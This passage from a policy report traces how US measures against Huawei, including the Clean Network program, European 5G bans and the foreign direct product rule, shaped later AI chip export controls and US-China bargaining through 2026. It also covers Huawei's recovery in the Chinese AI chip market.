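The State Department meanwhile tried to turn separate national decisions into a coalition. Pompeo announced a "Clean Path" for traffic to American diplomatic posts in April 2020 and added five more parts in August. The descriptions below follow *The Clean Network Initiative as an Element of the U.S.-China Competition* (2021), a paper from PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute.

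| Part | Aim |
|---|---|
| Clean Path | Keep equipment from untrusted suppliers out of 5G traffic to and from American diplomatic posts |
| Clean Carrier | Keep Chinese carriers disconnected from American telecommunications networks |
| Clean Store | Remove untrusted apps from American app stores |
| Clean Apps | Stop untrusted Chinese phone makers from offering trusted apps on their devices |
| Clean Cloud | Keep sensitive American data away from Chinese cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent |
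| Clean Cable | Protect undersea cables to the United States from use for spying |

The State Department counted more than 30 participating countries in August, and 53 countries and 180 telecommunications companies by late November. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy's *Tech Statecraft* later gave totals of 60 countries and 200 companies. The institute is named after Keith Krach, who had led the program as an under secretary of state.

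These numbers are a poor measure of what members did. Governments joined through political declarations, and PISM found no plans for regular meetings or a permanent organization. Companies committed to using trustworthy equipment. Most of the six parts concerned American networks and data, so foreign governments that joined were mainly endorsing trusted 5G suppliers. Brazil endorsed the principles in November 2020 but let its carriers use Huawei equipment in their commercial 5G networks the following year. Britain banned Huawei without making a clear declaration on the program.

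The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, warned that American policy could fragment it. David Fidler's *The Clean Network Program* (2020) also cited the cyber policy scholar Jason Healey, who thought the program's focus on China neglected other threats to privacy and security. China responded with its own data security initiative, which attracted interest from Russia, Pakistan and a few others.

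### Early bans in the Pacific, slow ones in Europe

Australia barred Huawei from 5G in August 2018, before Pompeo's public threats and the Entity List rules. Gilding's account suggests that Australia's own security assessment was decisive. In December 2018 Japan adopted procurement rules that kept Huawei and ZTE out of government contracts without naming them, and its big carriers chose other suppliers for 5G. Both governments were close to Washington, but they acted before it imposed the chip rules.

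Germany had more to lose because China was its largest trading partner and its operators relied heavily on Huawei. In 2019 the German government favored stricter security requirements for all suppliers over a ban on Chinese ones. The European Union took a similar approach in its 5G "toolbox" of January 2020, which did not name China and allowed member states to restrict risky suppliers without requiring them to. According to Lee, Chinese companies had supplied more than half of Europe's 4G radio equipment.

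In July 2024 the German government and the country's operators agreed on a partial removal of Chinese technology from 5G networks. The operators would remove Huawei and ZTE components from the core by the end of 2026 and replace the Chinese management software in their access networks by the end of 2029, but they could keep the antennas and base stations. This arrangement, still in place in 2025, was closer to Britain's position of January 2020 than to the American one. In November 2025 Chancellor Friedrich Merz ruled out Chinese components in future 6G networks.

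Germany may now stop distinguishing between core and edge. Its network regulator is considering whether to class 5G base stations as especially sensitive components for the first time (Semlali, 2026, *L'Allemagne envisage d'élargir les restrictions visant les équipements chinois*). That could push Huawei and ZTE out of the German market. Spain, the other EU country most exposed to Chinese suppliers, has decided to keep Huawei in its mobile networks, according to El Español's *Alemania allana el camino para expulsar a Huawei* (2026).

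The European Commission wants binding rules for the whole EU. In January 2026 it proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let it designate entire countries as cybersecurity risks and exclude suppliers tied to them from essential infrastructure. Operators would have 36 months to remove high-risk equipment. Member states have since asked for a more flexible deadline, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers* (2026).

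Operators object mainly to the cost. In *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily reported that the chief executives of 17 European telecommunications companies had warned that removal could consume the money needed for 5G and 6G and disrupt service. Xinhua's *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines* (2026) reports that an executive of Magenta Telekom cited an estimate of up to 40 billion euros for operators across Europe. She wanted certification and security requirements instead of a ban based on a supplier's country of origin. The estimate, an upper figure, comes from the GSMA, the operators' own trade association. Gilding objected that such estimates tend to leave out the cost of guarding against a risky supplier for as long as its equipment is in use. Certification can show that a product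 is sound when inspectors test it, but it does not address what Beijing might later order the supplier to do.

By early December 2026, EU governments had reportedly dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. They kept the power to ban or remove individual companies' equipment, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). Huawei remains exposed to restrictions under the draft. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, argued that refusing to name adversaries could weaken Europe's influence.

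## How the contest over Huawei fed into AI race policy

When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he made winning an AI race the aim of his technology policy. That policy resembles the campaign against Huawei in its language, its legal tools and some of its officials. The legal tools come directly from that campaign, although Joe Biden's administration reshaped them first. The language had several other sources as well. Trump has also let China buy some of the chips that were blocked under the rules he inherited.

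### From the race to 5G to the AI race

In early 2019 Trump described a race over mobile networks. On April 12, five weeks before BIS listed Huawei, he said in a speech published by the White House that "the race to 5G is a race America must win." TechCentral's *Trump warns US must win 5G 'race'* (2019) described tight competition with China and other nations, but Trump proposed domestic remedies, namely fewer regulations and more radio spectrum. Two weeks after the Huawei listing, the president's science office still referred to a "global race" in *Ensuring America Reaches Its 5G Potential* (2019).

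Trump's February 2019 order on AI, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, had a calmer tone and did not name China. It directed agencies to invest in research, share data and train workers. It also aimed to open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

By 2025 the race was about AI. Trump's order of January 23 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*. As in the 5G speech, one of the main remedies was deregulation at home. When leaders of AI companies called for slower development for safety reasons in September 2026, Trump insisted on keeping the lead over China because "whoever wins in AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026).

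The plan recommends keeping "foreign adversary" technology out of the energy and telecommunications systems that AI depends on. This has a more specific precedent in Trump's supply chain order of May 2019, which used the same term for the same kind of risk.

The broader language of an AI race can be explained without Huawei. In 2017 China's government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. The next year Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in the same defense act that gave BIS a permanent legal basis for export controls. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that America was unprepared to compete in the AI era and urged the country to stay two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

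In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a low reported cost. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. He had signed his AI order four days earlier, so alarm over DeepSeek probably did not prompt the order, but it came early enough to influence the July plan.

### Officials in both terms

Michael Kratsios is the clearest personal link. He was the White House's chief technology officer from 2019 to 2021 and became director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. He signed the AI Action Plan with David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. As a senator, Rubio had pressed BIS to tighten its restrictions on SMIC. His department and the Treasury helped draft new chip restrictions in November 2026, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip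 Fight Tests Ties* (2026).

Keith Krach, who led the Clean Network, has made a similar case about AI from outside government. He warned in Compton's *China narrows America's AI lead as Huawei expands its global tech footprint* (2026) that Huawei's expansion abroad was helping Beijing narrow the American lead.

These careers are weak evidence that policy was continuous. Kratsios's office did not write the Huawei rules, and neither Sacks nor Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick held a post in the first administration. Trump's own conduct is stronger evidence, since he again treated export controls as something to discuss in trade talks.

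### From one company's chips to a whole country's

The foreign direct product rule of 2020 brought chips made abroad with American tools under the EAR when Huawei was the customer. In February 2022 the Biden administration applied a version of the rule to all of Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. On October 7, 2022, it turned the rule on Chinese AI. The new versions still depended on American technology or equipment in the production process, but they changed the other conditions:

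- **Advanced chips:** A chip above a set performance level now needed a license for any customer in China.
- **Supercomputers:** Even a less powerful chip needed a license if the seller knew it was going into a Chinese supercomputer above a set size.
- **Listed organizations:** BIS gave 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List a "footnote 4", which works much like Huawei's footnote 1. Sugon, SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, all listed in 2019, were among them.

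The performance threshold covered Nvidia's A100, an AI chip released in 2020, and everything more capable. Chris McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the purpose was to hinder China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale. BIS had justified its 2019 and 2020 measures against Huawei by the company's own conduct, but by 2022 it was targeting China's computing power regardless of what an individual buyer had done.

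A year later BIS extended footnote 4 to two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries. Foundries then needed a license to send them finished chips, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*. HiSilicon had faced the same restriction since May 2020.

The AI Action Plan names the foreign direct product rule and recommends using it, along with tariffs, against allies whose companies sell China what American companies may not. Trump's second administration thus adopted a tool that his first had built for Huawei and Biden's had widened.

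### Selling chips to China and restricting them

In a May 2025 announcement, BIS dropped Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips that the government had never enforced, and warned companies against using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology, so they were subject to the EAR and anyone using them without a license risked violating the rules. An early version of the warning covered use "anywhere in the world", but BIS soon removed the phrase.

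Like the 5G campaign, the warning was meant to discourage other countries from buying Huawei equipment, but this time the United States also had its own products to sell. In July 2025 Trump ordered a program to export complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, models and cloud services.

Trump also allowed some chip sales to China. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within Biden's limits. Trump's administration restricted it in April 2025, then allowed sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner criticized this arrangement as helping Beijing catch up. On December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200. McGuire calculated that this chip has more than six times the H20's processing power and nine times the maximum that the existing limits allowed.

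In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for the H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* explains. Sellers must show that enough chips remain for American customers and have each shipment tested in the United States. They must also tell BIS which Chinese companies will use the chips remotely.

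Trump had promised Huawei's suppliers similar relief at Osaka in 2019, but the written presumption of denial stayed in place and the government took no share of the sales. His second administration also made an export control an explicit part of a trade deal. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones, so it would no longer have had to list affiliates one by one, as it had with Huawei's. It suspended the rule for a year from November 10 under a deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025).

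### The November 2026 rule and the meeting with Xi

Chinese companies could still rent American AI chips in other countries. On November 16, 2026, as Trump left for Asia, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule to limit this. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the center will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. BIS reviews applications case by case. The requirement exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days to obtain a license.

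BIS called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". The table shows why, using the example of an A100-class chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The other Chinese company is not on the Entity List.

| From | Huawei buys the chip | Another Chinese company buys it | The other company rents it in a foreign data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | License needed | No license needed | No license needed |
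| October 2022 | License needed | License needed | No license needed |
| November 2026 | License needed | License needed | License needed if the center provides significant computing power to Chinese companies |

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.

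The administration was divided over how hard to press China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had just criticized Commerce for acting late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing, and said "I understand both sides of it," according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

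The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures. The meeting neither changed the rule nor produced a new agreement on advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

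Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described this as separate from the competition between the countries. He said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy. The rule could still come up in later bargaining. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027.

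### Huawei's recovery

Huawei began to recover from its losses of 2020 and 2021 while Washington was widening its export controls. In 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. Brookings' *Ball game's over* took the phone as proof that Huawei could again compete with American products. In 2020, a Commerce official had expected BIS to be able to stop SMIC at 10 nanometers, but SMIC had now passed that point.

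Huawei's Ascend AI chips became more important to the rivalry with the United States, but Chinese factories did not make all of them. McGuire writes that in 2023 and 2024 TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon that go into finished chips. If so, some of Huawei's progress came from breaches of the 2020 rule, and that progress is a poor measure of what Chinese factories could do alone.

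Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, the Financial Times reported on May 1, 2026, citing unnamed sources and orders already received. Reuters' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to jump at least 60% this year* (2026) relayed the estimate and added that most of the orders were for the Ascend 950PR, which had entered mass production in March. The customers included Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The forecast depended on Huawei being able to make the chips.

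By June Huawei had overtaken Nvidia in China. The brokerage Bernstein estimated that each had about 40 percent of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025 and forecast that Huawei would have about 50 percent and Nvidia 8 percent in 2026. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reported these figures and said some analysts consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures.

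### Whether the controls created a rival

*Huawei's chairman officially thanks the US government* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, thanked the United States because its bans had enabled China's chip industry "to truly grow". Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Associated Press that his company had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before US export controls shut it out, and that its Chinese competitors have since become "giants". Both men have an interest in saying this, since Xu is promoting Huawei's success and Huang wants to sell chips in China.

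Some researchers outside the chip industry reach a similar conclusion. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of American chips pushes China to develop its own. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a race looking backwards* (2026) adds that American leadership came from innovation, and that obstructing China is no substitute for it.

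But China's drive for self-reliance began before the Huawei listing. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in October 2018, seven months before BIS listed the company. The controls gave Huawei an urgent reason to find Chinese factories and later reduced competition in its home market. But the rules that shut out Nvidia date from 2022 and after, so the first-term measures explain only part of Huawei's lead.

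McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argued that the same record proved the controls worked. He compared the companies' total computing power, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. On a generous assumption, Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, about 18 percent of Nvidia's 4.5 million, but because Huawei's chips were much weaker, their total computing power would be only about 5 percent of Nvidia's. McGuire expected that share to fall to 2 percent by 2027 even if Huawei raised its output to four million, because Nvidia's chips were improving much faster. He attributed Huawei's lag to the controls on chipmaking equipment, which had left SMIC unable to move beyond 7 nanometers.

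Events in 2026 have supported part of this analysis. In June, demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply, and in September analysts noted that Chinese companies often still trained their models on American chips. Evidence of smuggling also supports it. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) put the value of restricted Nvidia chips that had reached Chinese hands at $10 billion, though Huang told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws.

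Two of McGuire's other judgments look weaker. He expected no Huawei chip more powerful than the H200 until late 2027, but by some measures the Ascend 950 is already close to the H200. He also considered China's refusal to import the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. Trump then offered better chips, and in November 2026 Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for them. Beijing seems willing to accept a chip shortage now to secure customers for its own industry.

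Huawei can therefore dominate a home market that its strongest competitor has largely lost and still not make enough chips to meet demand, leaving China short of computing power. Whether that shortage will last long enough to justify giving Huawei those customers depends mostly on chipmaking equipment. The two camps partly agree on restricting that equipment. The think tank ITIF (2025) argues that broad bans on chip sales hasten China's rise, but it wants Washington and its allies to keep withholding the most advanced chipmaking machines. McGuire traces those equipment controls to Trump's first term.
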